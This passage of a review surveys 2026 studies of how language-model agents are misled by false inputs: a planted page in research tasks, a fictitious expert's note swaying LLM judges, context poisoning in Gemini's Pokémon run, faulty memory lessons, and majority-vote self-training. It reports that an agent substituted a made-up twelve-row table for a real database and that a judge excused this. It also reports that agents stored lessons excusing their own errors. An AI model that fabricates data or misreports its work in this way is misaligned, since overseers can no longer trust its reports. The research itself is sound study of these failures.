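MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Its main problem had been weighing the documents, which more reading doesn't fix. Each world contains three documents for each candidate, and the correct candidate has the stronger case because its records are first-hand and date from the time. If a model ignores this difference, the evidence is evenly balanced however much it reads. The first instruction could even push it towards the wrong candidate, since an agent that already leans towards Vantiel must look for evidence against Vantiel, and will find three documents. Xiao and Yu did not test this explanation, and they describe the trials with instructions as exploratory.

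### One false page in a long research task

Real pages are much longer than these documents, and a real investigation may involve dozens of searches. In two other projects from 2026, researchers used longer tasks and planted a false page among the material. The planted page represents the ordinary errors that any agent meets on the web, and the results show how agents search and judge after coming across one.

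*DRNoise* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks in which no true document states the answer. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and arrival records to work out that it was Brindle Components. A separate chain of payment and gate records leads to the same answer. In the second condition, the researchers added a short trade article that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both requirements, and changed nothing else in the collection.

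| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13% of the tasks even without the false page. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 22%, inside a different research framework called MiroFlow.

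The false page reduced GPT-5.4's average number of searches per task from 7.1 to 4.5. The share of tasks in which the model collected one complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. It found at least one true record in every task, but a single record is seldom enough to settle the question. Refuting the false answer may take several searches, although finding it takes only one.

The researchers describe this with a simple model of stopping. Suppose an agent has read the false claim and needs $m$ more searches to collect the records that refute it. Before each search, it stops with probability $s$ and gives the false answer. The chance that it gets as far as the refutation is

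$$(1-s)^m.$$

With $s=0.2$ and $m=5$ this is about 33%, so the agent gives the false answer two times in three even if it always recognises a refutation when it has one. If a search brings useful records only with probability $p$, the chance falls to

$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

when there is no limit on the number of searches. For $p=0.5$ that is about 13%. Allowing more searches doesn't help an agent that has already stopped, just as more rounds don't help the two-option learner once it has quit. The researchers did not estimate $s$ or $p$ for any real model.

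With all the original records in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks when the false page was absent and 91 when it was present. This supports this account, since the model could usually reconcile the conflict once it no longer had to gather the evidence. However, early stopping does not explain every failure. In one task, GPT-5.4 made nine searches with the false page present and only five without it. Its results twice included a record showing that a supplier called Rook Machining had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30, but it still named Rook Machining as the supplier that was always on time.

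In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write long reports, using two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. They took 100 open-ended research questions and invented a false conclusion for each. For example, they claimed that a chemistry program had a new keyword that solved a known problem in simulating catalysts, and they made up accuracy figures and a journal review to support the claim. They then generated documents supporting each false conclusion and put them among the agents' search results. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

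No report reached the false conclusion without the false documents, but 54.7% did with just one, averaged over the six combinations. Adding more made little difference, with a rate of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. The style of the documents mattered more than their number. Documents written like scientific papers persuaded the agents in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for social media posts making the same claims.

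The position of the false documents in the results made almost no difference, with rates of 66.2% at the top of the list and 64.5% at the bottom. This seems to conflict with Xiao and Yu's result on order, but differences between the tasks could explain it. Xiao and Yu's agents had three steps and a direct contradiction on the first page, so order could determine which document they opened or believed. Zhu and colleagues' agents could search many times, and the false claims in that study were so specific that an ordinary web page would seldom contradict them outright.

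Agents were least likely to adopt a false conclusion when the false documents arrived early. They adopted 40.5% of false conclusions that entered with the first search, 44.2% of those that entered midway and 85.5% of those that entered just before the agent wrote its report. If agents were caught in a selection loop, building later searches around an early false claim, the earliest claims should have done the most damage. Further research evidently diluted or displaced the false claim more often than it reinforced it. The average may hide individual runs in which the agent searched for confirmation, but it counts against the idea that a long investigation usually entrenches an early mistake.

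Zhu and colleagues also split each failure rate into how often the agent retrieved a false document and how often it then adopted the document's conclusion. In WebThinker, the model Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those, for a failure rate of 55%. Qwen3.5-397B retrieved one in 98% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 51% of those, for a failure rate of 50%. The failure rates are close, but Intern-S1-Pro avoided failure mainly by not retrieving a false document, while Qwen3.5-397B usually retrieved one without adopting its conclusion when it avoided failure.

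The same three models that drove the research agents could recognise the documents as false when that was their only task. They were among five models with web search that had checked every document before the experiment, and the researchers kept only those that all five called misleading. But the agents often didn't check the claims while writing a report.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted 27% of the false conclusions after one document and 54% after three. It was much more sensitive to the apparent source than the open-source systems, and adopted only 8% when the document came from an obscure publisher. But the researchers had to supply the documents as the user's own files, which may have made the system treat them differently from pages it found itself.

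### What the defences achieved

In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify helped GPT-5.4 only a little. Telling it to check its answer against the retrieved evidence and not to stop at the first plausible answer raised its score with the false page present from 12 to 28 tasks out of 100. Two more specific instructions, which warned it against relying on summaries that state an answer directly and told it to go back to the underlying records, raised the score to 67 and 64. But these instructions in effect told the agent in advance how the false page would mislead it. On the open web, summaries are often right and raw records are sometimes wrong, so the same advice might help less there.

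Zhu and colleagues tested a verification prompt given before the research, a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, and both together. Without any defence, DeerFlow adopted between 60% and 76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. The prompt reduced this to 37-57%, the second agent to 20-58%, and the combination to 15-62%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination worked slightly worse than either defence alone. The second agent runs on the same model as the first and searches the same collection, which still contains the false documents, so it can find support for the same false conclusion and treat it as confirmation. A reviewer with other sources, or a measurement of the thing in question, would be closer to an independent check.

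### Judges that gather their own evidence

Developers increasingly use a language model to review another agent's work. Such a judge may have tools to open files, query databases and run tests. In principle, this makes it more reliable than a model that only reads a transcript, because it can check whether the work is done. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a judge relies on what it finds when someone has already told it the verdict.

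Researchers had four models judge whether an agent had succeeded at nearly 1,000 completed tasks, including database work, file management and software repairs. Automatic tests had already established the correct answers. Each model judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with one sentence added to the prompt, in which a domain expert who had already reviewed the work confidently gave the opposite verdict. When the model had originally been right, this sentence was false, yet it reversed 38% of the correct verdicts by Claude Opus 4.7, 28% by GPT-OSS-120B, 24% by Qwen3-235B and 11% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's figure may be low partly because it was judging its own work in two of the five sets of tasks.

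In one task an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the records, checked several of them and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it made much the same checks and wrote that the migration had very probably succeeded, but deferred to the expert and failed the work with 70% confidence. Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare such pairs of runs. They classed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it.

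Other reversals began during the search. One agent was supposed to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but it made up a table of twelve and analysed that instead. A judge without a note made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. A judge with a note that the work was complete made 11 calls, never looked at the real tables and rated it 95%. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data but dismissed this as a minor concern. The judge's belief that the work was complete led it to skip evidence that could have corrected that belief. This pattern was more common among the two open-weight judges than among the Claude models.

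Longer investigations correlated with more reversals for the Claude judges and with fewer for the other two. The correlations are weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in absolute value, and harder tasks may cause both long investigations and doubtful verdicts. Still, the correlations don't support the idea that a judge only needs to look longer.

Deferring to an expert can be correct. The judges were right about 70-76% of the time on their own, and they had no way to detect that the expert was fictitious. Suppose a judge's own investigation puts the chance that the work succeeded at 75%, which is odds of three to one. An expert who is right nine times in ten says that it failed. If their errors are unrelated, the odds become three to nine, so the judge should lower that chance to 25% and change its verdict. But the judge that had counted all 200 records should have kept its verdict, because an unexplained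 opinion should hardly matter after a decisive check. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average, though a few of those reversals may be chance variation between runs.

The notes also helped when a judge's first verdict was wrong. In those cases the expert's contradiction was true, and it often led the judge to correct itself. Across all the tasks, Sonnet 4.6 gained as much from true notes as it lost to false ones, and its accuracy stayed at about 75%. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. The models that compared the runs attributed about a third of the corrections to a check that the judge had previously skipped.

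A one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable worked best of the four remedies Brown and colleagues tried. It cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, averaged over the five sets of tasks, but also cut useful corrections from 30% to 12%. At these rates, the warning improves accuracy only if more than about 58% of the notes that contradict the judge are false.

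## Agents that learn from their own notes

An agent that works for days or weeks produces more text than its context can hold, so it writes notes and continues from those. If the notes contain a false statement, the agent rereads it every time it consults them. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of language models, includes an unusually public example. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, set one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to play the video game Pokémon Blue live on the streaming site Twitch.

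Zhang's software translated the state of the game into text and turned the model's decisions into button presses. Every 100 turns the agent replaced its list of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. It also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns a second instance of the model read the same material, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations (statements a model has made up).

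Partway through Pokémon Blue, a guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In two later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. The model had evidently learned about both versions in training, and several times it concluded that it needed TEA. Google reports that the model spent "many, many hours" searching for the item or trying to hand it over.

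Failing to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the TEA lies in one of 20 places, all equally likely. After it has searched $n$ of them in vain, the probability that the TEA exists is

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-n/20)}{0.9\,(1-n/20)+0.1}.$$

The probability is still 82% after ten places and 69% after fifteen, and it drops below one half only at the eighteenth. Even this slow progress can be lost if a summary keeps the goal of finding the TEA but omits the places already searched, which puts the agent back at 90%. Offering the guard a lemonade would have settled the question, but an agent that is sure about the TEA sees no reason to try. Since the lemonade was available all along, the belief fits the definition of entrenchment used here. Nobody measured whether the model also became more confident.

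Google calls it "context poisoning" when misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries. Undoing it can take a very long time, though Google doesn't give a figure in hours or say whether the TEA claim spread this way. In one example, the model planned to walk into a house and out again to try to make a guard move. In another, it let all its Pokémon faint, losing half its money, so that the game would return it to the nearest town, though it could have walked out. Much of the delay is probably due to the false claim being repeated across the context. If the agent corrects a goal while an old summary still contains the claim, the next revision may bring the old goal back.

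The critic sometimes made matters worse, and Google names it as one source of the fixations. It ran on the same model and read the same goals and summaries, so it was not an outside check. The map was a better safeguard. As the agent walked around, the software recorded each square directly from the game's memory, so false beliefs could not change the record. The length of the history also seems to matter. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans, though Google calls this observation anecdotal. The search agents that continued along a dead-end history behaved similarly.

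The agent finished the game after 813 hours. A second run, which began on May 22, took half as long, at 406.5 hours. This time the prompt told the model to act as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. Google judges that this worked at least in part, because the second run avoided several hallucinations from other games. The instruction may also have deprived the model of some useful knowledge at a few critical points.

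The saving of 406.5 hours can't be credited to the instruction alone. Zhang kept changing the software during the first run, while the second used the finished version from the start. For example, he added a tool for boulder puzzles only after the model had solved two of the four in a late dungeon by itself. The second run also used a newer version of the model. Its route was different and included a hard optional dungeon, which should have made it slower. With only one run of each kind, luck may also have contributed. The agent needed 17 attempts to fetch two required items from a nature reserve in the first run and five in the second, a difference unrelated to TEA. Isolating the instruction's effect would require repeated runs with and without it, using the same model and software.

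### Memory that lasts across tasks

Many agents also carry notes from one task to the next. When a task arrives, the software retrieves the stored records that most resemble it. The model reads them and acts. The agent then records what it did, and may retrieve that record for a later task. Some systems store the full list of actions and observations, called a trajectory. Others store a lesson, a rule or summary drawn from one or more trajectories. In both cases, the agent's beliefs guide its actions and so influence what it can record.

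Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this cycle in three agents that store trajectories or answers. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one predicts a path for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored records and worked through a sequence of 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

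For every task, the researchers measured how closely it resembled the earlier tasks the agent retrieved, and how closely the agent's output resembled the outputs stored with them. The two similarities rose together, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. If a new task looks much like an old one, the agent does much the same as before, even if that was wrong. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so it isn't confined to the smallest models.

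The researchers then varied the rule for adding new records to memory. The "strict" rule, a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, admitted a record only if its output matched the known correct answer closely enough. The "coarse" rule left the decision to a language model.

| Rule for new records | Patient records: correct | Driving: success | Network attacks: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit none | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
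| Admit all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did about the same. Relying on the language model's judgement helped the patient-records agent a great deal but left the driving agent worse off than storing nothing new. The strict rule worked best for all three agents. It also left the patient-records agent with a smaller memory, 1,012 records compared with 2,411.

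Simple arithmetic shows how a good memory can decay. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time when it retrieves a correct record and 40% of the time when it retrieves a wrong one. If it starts with only correct records, it succeeds 80% of the time. If it stores every result, the share of correct records drifts towards its own success rate $p$, which must therefore satisfy

$$p = 0.8\,p + 0.4\,(1-p),$$

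and so $p$ falls to 67%. A filter that admits every correct result and 30% of the wrong ones holds it at 77%. The errors level off because the agent sometimes succeeds in spite of a bad example. If it never did, so that 0.4 became 0, the only solution would be $p=0$, and the memory would slowly fill up with failures. This leaves out the benefit of a larger memory, which is more likely to contain a close match.

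Xiong and colleagues measured how much harm inherited errors do by giving the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replacing its stored paths with the correct ones. At first, the agent did worse with its own records than with the corrected ones under every admission rule. This gap widened as the agent worked under the "admit all" and coarse rules. Under the strict rule it closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records.

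This is encouraging, but it comes from one of three agents, and the crossover came near the end of a sequence of 2,000 cases. The memory could also still contain somewhat inaccurate paths, because the strict rule counted a predicted path as a success if its average distance from the true one was below a threshold. The agent's own successful paths may simply have been easier for it to imitate.

### Deleting records that turned out badly

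An agent can also correct its memory later by deleting records that lead to poor results. Xiong and colleagues tried two deletion rules. The first deletes any record the agent has seldom retrieved recently. The second deletes any record the agent has retrieved more than a set number of times if the tasks it was used for have gone badly on average.

Deleting unused records mainly saved space. With strict admission, it cut the patient-records agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. Deleting records based on their results improved the agents, provided the results came from the strict comparison with correct answers. The network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7%, and the patient-records agent's from 38.9% to 42.7%.

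When a language model judged the results, the same deletion rule lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's from 37.0% to 34.0%. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the judge's limited knowledge of the tasks, which led it to discard some useful records. The same judge also decided which records to admit, so its mistakes affected both additions and deletions. Training a model on labels it produced itself creates a similar problem.

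### The self-confirmation trap

Lessons add another source of error, because the agent has to interpret what happened. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task whose rules forbid using travel certificates to pay for a reservation change. The agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent mistakenly concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores the advice to reorder them and try again.

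They call this a self-confirmation trap. The agent makes an error while it works, then endorses or excuses the error in a lesson it stores for later use. An accurate note of a failure is not a trap, and neither is a mistake that first appears when the agent writes the lesson. In the example, the system's rejection of the payment was an outside check, but the agent explained it away.

To find out how common such traps are, Zhu and colleagues used simulated retail customer-service tasks that at least one run had failed. Three annotators, who did not know which method had produced each lesson, compared the stored lessons with the evidence. A separate test measured how well an agent did with each kind of lesson on retail tasks that had not been used to write the lessons. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 82.2% of those tasks.

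| How the lessons were made | Lessons that were traps | Success on new retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reflects on one run | 22% | 82.3% |
| The agent judges one run a success or failure and extracts reasoning lessons | 16% | 82.9% |
| The agent compares four of its own runs | 11% | 85.0% |
| Two models do the task, a third writes the lessons, the first two review them | 5% | 87.0% |

The annotated tasks all included a failed run, so traps may be rarer in an ordinary memory. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many lessons the annotators judged, so it's hard to say how precise the percentages are.

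The last row shows the paper's own method. Two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model, which did not attempt the task, compares the four trajectories and proposes lessons, stating when each applies. The first two models then vote separately on every lesson, and only those that both approve go into memory.

On a fixed set of proposed lessons, 80% of which were correct, one reviewer model rejected 60% of the wrong lessons and the other rejected 68%. Together they rejected 88%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have approved 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the wrong lessons, close to the actual 12%. The two models evidently missed largely different wrong lessons, which is the main reason to use a second model. However, together they also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

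The review uses only the trajectories already collected, without rerunning the task to test a lesson, so a misconception that both models share would pass review. Review accounts for only part of the benefit. On retail tasks that had been used to build the memory, an agent that reflected on one run succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the method without review and 88.6% with it.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether a bad lesson changes what an agent does. They picked new retail tasks for which the agent's memory returned a confirmed trap, and ran the tasks with the lesson unchanged, with it removed, and with its false claim corrected. They did 60 runs of each kind and kept all other retrieved lessons the same. The original error recurred in 50% of runs with the trap, 30% without it and 20% with the corrected lesson. The success rates were 40%, 55% and 65%, respectively.

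This is direct evidence that a stored error affects later work. Removing the note doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model made the same mistake in three out of ten runs without it. Correcting the note worked better than removing it because the corrected note warned the agent against an error it was already prone to.

### How a deleted rule can return

After a bad rule is deleted from an agent's memory, the memory may still contain records of the actions the rule caused. The agent in the opening example wrongly believed that a supplier had dropped its old file format. Suppose it stores the rule "convert the supplier's files before importing them" and follows it for a month, until someone notices the mistake and deletes the rule. The month's trajectories remain in memory, and every one includes a conversion. When the agent next draws lessons from its past work, it may well conclude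 that it should convert the supplier's files.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They separate it into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the records from which an agent writes a new rule include at least one made with a faulty rule in its context. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ the probability that the memory admits it. A faulty rule with such an ancestor enters memory with probability

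$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, this comes to 18% each time the agent writes a rule. If the values stayed the same and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one such rule in ten attempts would be 86%. Leaving out every trajectory made under the original rule brings $q$ to zero, but deleting the rule alone doesn't, because the old trajectories remain. A reviewer that catches every faulty rule brings $\eta$ to zero. Wang and colleagues stress that the formula describes a single step and doesn't imply that errors must grow.

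Their evidence that harmful rules lead to new harmful rules is correlational. They flagged a stored rule as harmful if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the rule than when it did not. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than those without one, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points.

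But a rule can be flagged just because it concerns a difficult kind of task. New rules drawn from the same tasks would then be flagged too, even if no error had passed from the old rules to the new ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for task difficulty and can't establish a cause. They also don't report how many rules were in each group, so the 55-point gap may be based on only a few. One convincing test would be to plant a rule known to be false, delete it after a while, and check whether the agent writes it again.

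### Keep the record, discard the lesson

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent keep its trajectories but not the lessons it draws from them. For each new task, it may write guidance from the most relevant trajectories, and it discards that guidance after the task. It can copy patterns from successes, draw up a strategy, list mistakes to avoid, or read the trajectories as they are. The agent chooses among these four options using a version of the upper confidence bound rule, and occasionally picks one at random.

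The study tested five arrangements with three open models on three sets of text-based tasks: household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments. Each agent practiced for ten rounds and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives the average success rate over all nine combinations of model and task set, and the results of two of the models on the science tasks. The average for an agent without memory is calculated from the individual results.

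| What the agent keeps | Average | Llama 4 Scout, science | Gemma 4, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 9.4% | 44.2% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 18.9% | 46.7% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% | 7.2% | 56.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary lessons | 59.9% | 30.6% | 54.1% |

The paper's title overstates its results. Agents that stored lessons did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations. Storing trajectories helped more, and storing both usually worked less well than storing trajectories alone. The clearest case of harm is Llama 4 Scout on the science tasks, where the agent with both kinds of memory did slightly worse than the one with none.

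On the science tasks, Gemma 4 did best with both trajectories and lessons, succeeding 56.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the proposed method, temporary lessons. The difference may be chance, since the success rate with temporary lessons had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across three repetitions. On the shopping tasks, Gemma also did better with both trajectories and lessons than with trajectories alone. A more capable model may write better lessons or better judge which ones apply, but three repetitions are too few to settle this.

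The arrangements in the table differ in several ways. In a closer comparison, the agent wrote guidance for each task in the same way, then either discarded it or stored it for later retrieval. Discarding worked better in all four combinations tested. Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household chores when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, succeeded on 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively. This is good evidence that stored lessons hurt performance in these settings, but it doesn't show that false content was the reason.

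### Notes that were once true, or true elsewhere

A note can be correct when the agent writes it and become false later. In the study Bronsdon reports, a memory that only grew did worse than no memory when notes became outdated. This could happen if, for example, a supplier has changed its download address five times and the agent has noted the original address and each new one. Its memory now holds six almost identically worded notes, only one of which is right. A search that ranks notes only by their similarity to the question can't distinguish the current address from the old ones. The agent therefore has about one chance in six of reading the right one first, whereas an agent without notes has to look the address up.

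Dating each note, or replacing the old value when a new one is recorded, deals with outdated notes more directly than strict admission or deletion. Strict admission doesn't help, because every note was true when it was written. Deleting unused notes doesn't help much, since the agent keeps retrieving notes on a subject that comes up often. Deleting notes that lead to poor results would work, but only after the agent had failed with the outdated note several times.

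Xiong and colleagues tested their agents in changing conditions by sorting the tasks into three groups and presenting one group after another. Performance held up fairly well. But while the kind of task changed, the correct answer to any given task stayed the same, so the experiment has little bearing on notes that have gone out of date.

Other notes are too general. An agent that has learned to search the cupboards first in one kitchen may write "always search the cupboards first", then waste time in another kitchen where everything is on the counter. The note is consistent with all the experience it was based on, so an evaluator that checks it only against that experience will approve it.

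One experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that such notes can get past a capable reviewer. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson on the shopping tasks before it was stored, the success rate of an agent that kept lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved lessons as a permanent layer to the agent that normally discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Presumably few of the approved lessons were plainly false. They may have been true of other tasks, or they may have distracted the agent from more relevant material, but the experiment doesn't show which.

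Xiong and colleagues found something similar in records of single tasks. Their agents deleted some records because of poor results. The tasks in these records were as similar to the current task as those in the records the agents kept, but the agent's output resembled the stored output much less, which suggests that the deleted records were of little use as examples. Similarity between tasks is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a note applies. Requiring the writer to state when a note applies may help. Zhu and colleagues had annotators rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly lessons specified their scope. The average was 3.4 when the agent had reflected alone and 4.3 when a third model had written the lessons with explicit conditions.

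### Lessons that the agent ignores

A bad note can mislead an agent only if the agent follows it. In *Large language model agents are not always faithful self-evolvers* (2026), which Zhu and colleagues cite, Zhao and colleagues made controlled changes to stored experience and showed that agents may ignore or misinterpret condensed lessons. This appears to contradict experience-following.

The two findings differ partly because they concern different kinds of text. In the experience-following experiments, agents read complete examples of earlier work on similar tasks, which a model can copy almost line by line. A model has to interpret a condensed lesson, such as "check the order status before offering a refund", before acting on it. An agent may well imitate the examples in its memory closely and give much less attention to the advice.

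The experiment with the confirmed traps also shows that a lesson can be ignored most of the time and still do considerable harm. Suppose that the agent either follows the bad lesson, and then always makes the error, or ignores it and makes the error in 30% of runs, as it did without the lesson. If it follows the lesson in a fraction $f$ of runs, then

$$f + 0.3\,(1-f) = 0.5,$$

which gives $f\approx 0.29$. On this assumption, the agent ignored the lesson in about seven runs out of ten, yet the error still became two thirds more common.

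Another experiment suggests that some models can resist bad advice. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next ready-made lessons for 30 tasks in a simulated collection of apps. It succeeded on 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, a drop of about one task. The model may have detected that the wrong lessons didn't work, but its success rate without lessons was also so low that it had little room to fall.

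These results differ in the size of the effect more than they conflict. Stored lessons made a large difference to Llama 4 Scout on household chores and a small one to Qwen3-Coder-Next. In the retail tests, an agent that reflected on single runs did no better or worse on new tasks than one with no memory, even though more than a fifth of the lessons annotated in that domain were traps. An agent is least likely to record the same error again when it often departs from its notes, because each departure gives it a chance to record a different result. But the unused note stays in the file, and a different model that reads the file later may follow the note more closely.

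## Models trained on their own most frequent answer

Letting a model grade its own answers during training is one of the most direct ways to put an error into its weights, where, unlike a false note, it can't simply be deleted. Developers have a practical reason to try this, because rewarding correct answers has made models much better at mathematics and programming but requires a way to check the answers. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to reduce this requirement, and warn that a reward becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

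Training models on their own answers is an older idea than today's language models. Suppose a developer has a few labelled photographs of cats and dogs and many unlabelled ones. The developer trains a classifier on the labelled photographs, uses it to label the rest, and then trains it again on all of them. The labels the classifier produces are called pseudo-labels, and the second round of training treats them as correct. If most of them are right, the extra examples help. But if all the dogs in the original labelled photographs were outdoors, the classifier may label a cat on a lawn as a dog, and training on that label strengthens the association between lawns and dogs. In a 2020 paper on pseudo-labelling, Arazo and colleagues called this problem "confirmation bias". A common precaution is to keep only high-confidence pseudo-labels, but this doesn't remove the mislabelled cat if the classifier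 labels animals on lawns as dogs with high confidence.

### Turning a vote into a reward

With language models, the pseudo-label usually comes from a vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this procedure:

1. Take a batch of questions without their answers (16 in most of the experiments).
2. Have the model write 32 solutions to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
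3. Read off the final answers and treat the most frequent one as correct.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
5. Adjust the weights to make the rewarded solutions more probable, then start again with the changed model.

This is a majority-vote reward, although the most common answer may make up well under half of the votes. It can work because a vote is often right when a single answer isn't. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of numbers, the right answer wins nearly every vote.

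What happens to one question under repeated training is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that agree with the winner. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if training ran to its optimum on a single vote, the new share would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. In other words, the odds of the winning answer are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update goes only part of the way, but in the same direction.

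Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 55% of the time and the right answer 45% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of the more frequent answer by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The wrong answer's share rises to 67% after one update, 85% after three, 94% after five and 99.5% after ten. A right answer that started at 55% would rise by the same amounts. The update doesn't depend on whether the more frequent answer is correct, so on a single question it can only strengthen a preference the model already has.

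That can still raise accuracy. If the right answer starts ahead on 70 of 100 such questions and the wrong one on the other 30, 52% of the model's answers are right at the start and almost 70% are right after ten updates. Its confidence, measured by how often it gives its most frequent answer, rises from 55% to 99.5%. That answer is right on 70 questions throughout, so the model goes from underconfident by 15 points to overconfident by nearly 30. On the other 30 questions, it has become more confident in a false answer, but anyone who looked only at the accuracy score would see an improvement.

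Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks very similar in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by majority vote on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Before training, it got seven of the problems right at least once in 16 tries. Afterwards, it got two right every time and the other 28 never, though its average accuracy hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%.

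The vote uses only a sample of the model's answers, so a less frequent answer can win by chance. In a vote among 33 solutions, an answer with a 45% share beats one with 55% about 28% of the time, and winning raises its chances in the next vote. If the 45% answer is the right one and every update is as large as in the example, it ends up on top in roughly one case in four. As with the urn in the policing example, the early draws matter most. A bigger sample makes these reversals rarer because it identifies the model's most frequent answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. When Ye and colleagues went from 8 solutions per question to 64 in one version of their method, training took five times as long and the average score stayed at 34.4%.

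The usual training algorithm also pushes hardest when the vote is least decisive. It compares each reward with the average for the same question and divides by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that if a fraction $f$ of the solutions agree with the winner, each of them then gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

The weight is 0.33 when $f=0.9$. It rises to 1.73 when $f=0.25$, where the winning answer has eight of 32 votes and is much more likely to be wrong.

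He et al. observed this sharpening when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a related reward that favours solutions the model itself finds probable. On 22 problems, training did not change whether the model's answer was right or wrong, but it made the model more confident in that answer. On two problems the answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong.

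### How one answer takes over

Longer training can do much worse than make each wrong favourite permanent. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems and tested it on recent competitions that weren't in any of them. Its peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training, whichever collection it had trained on. On two of the collections, it kept pace with a model trained on the true answers. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the model trained on true answers continued to improve. After 1,200 updates, the model replied to every question with a few meaningless words and the number 1.

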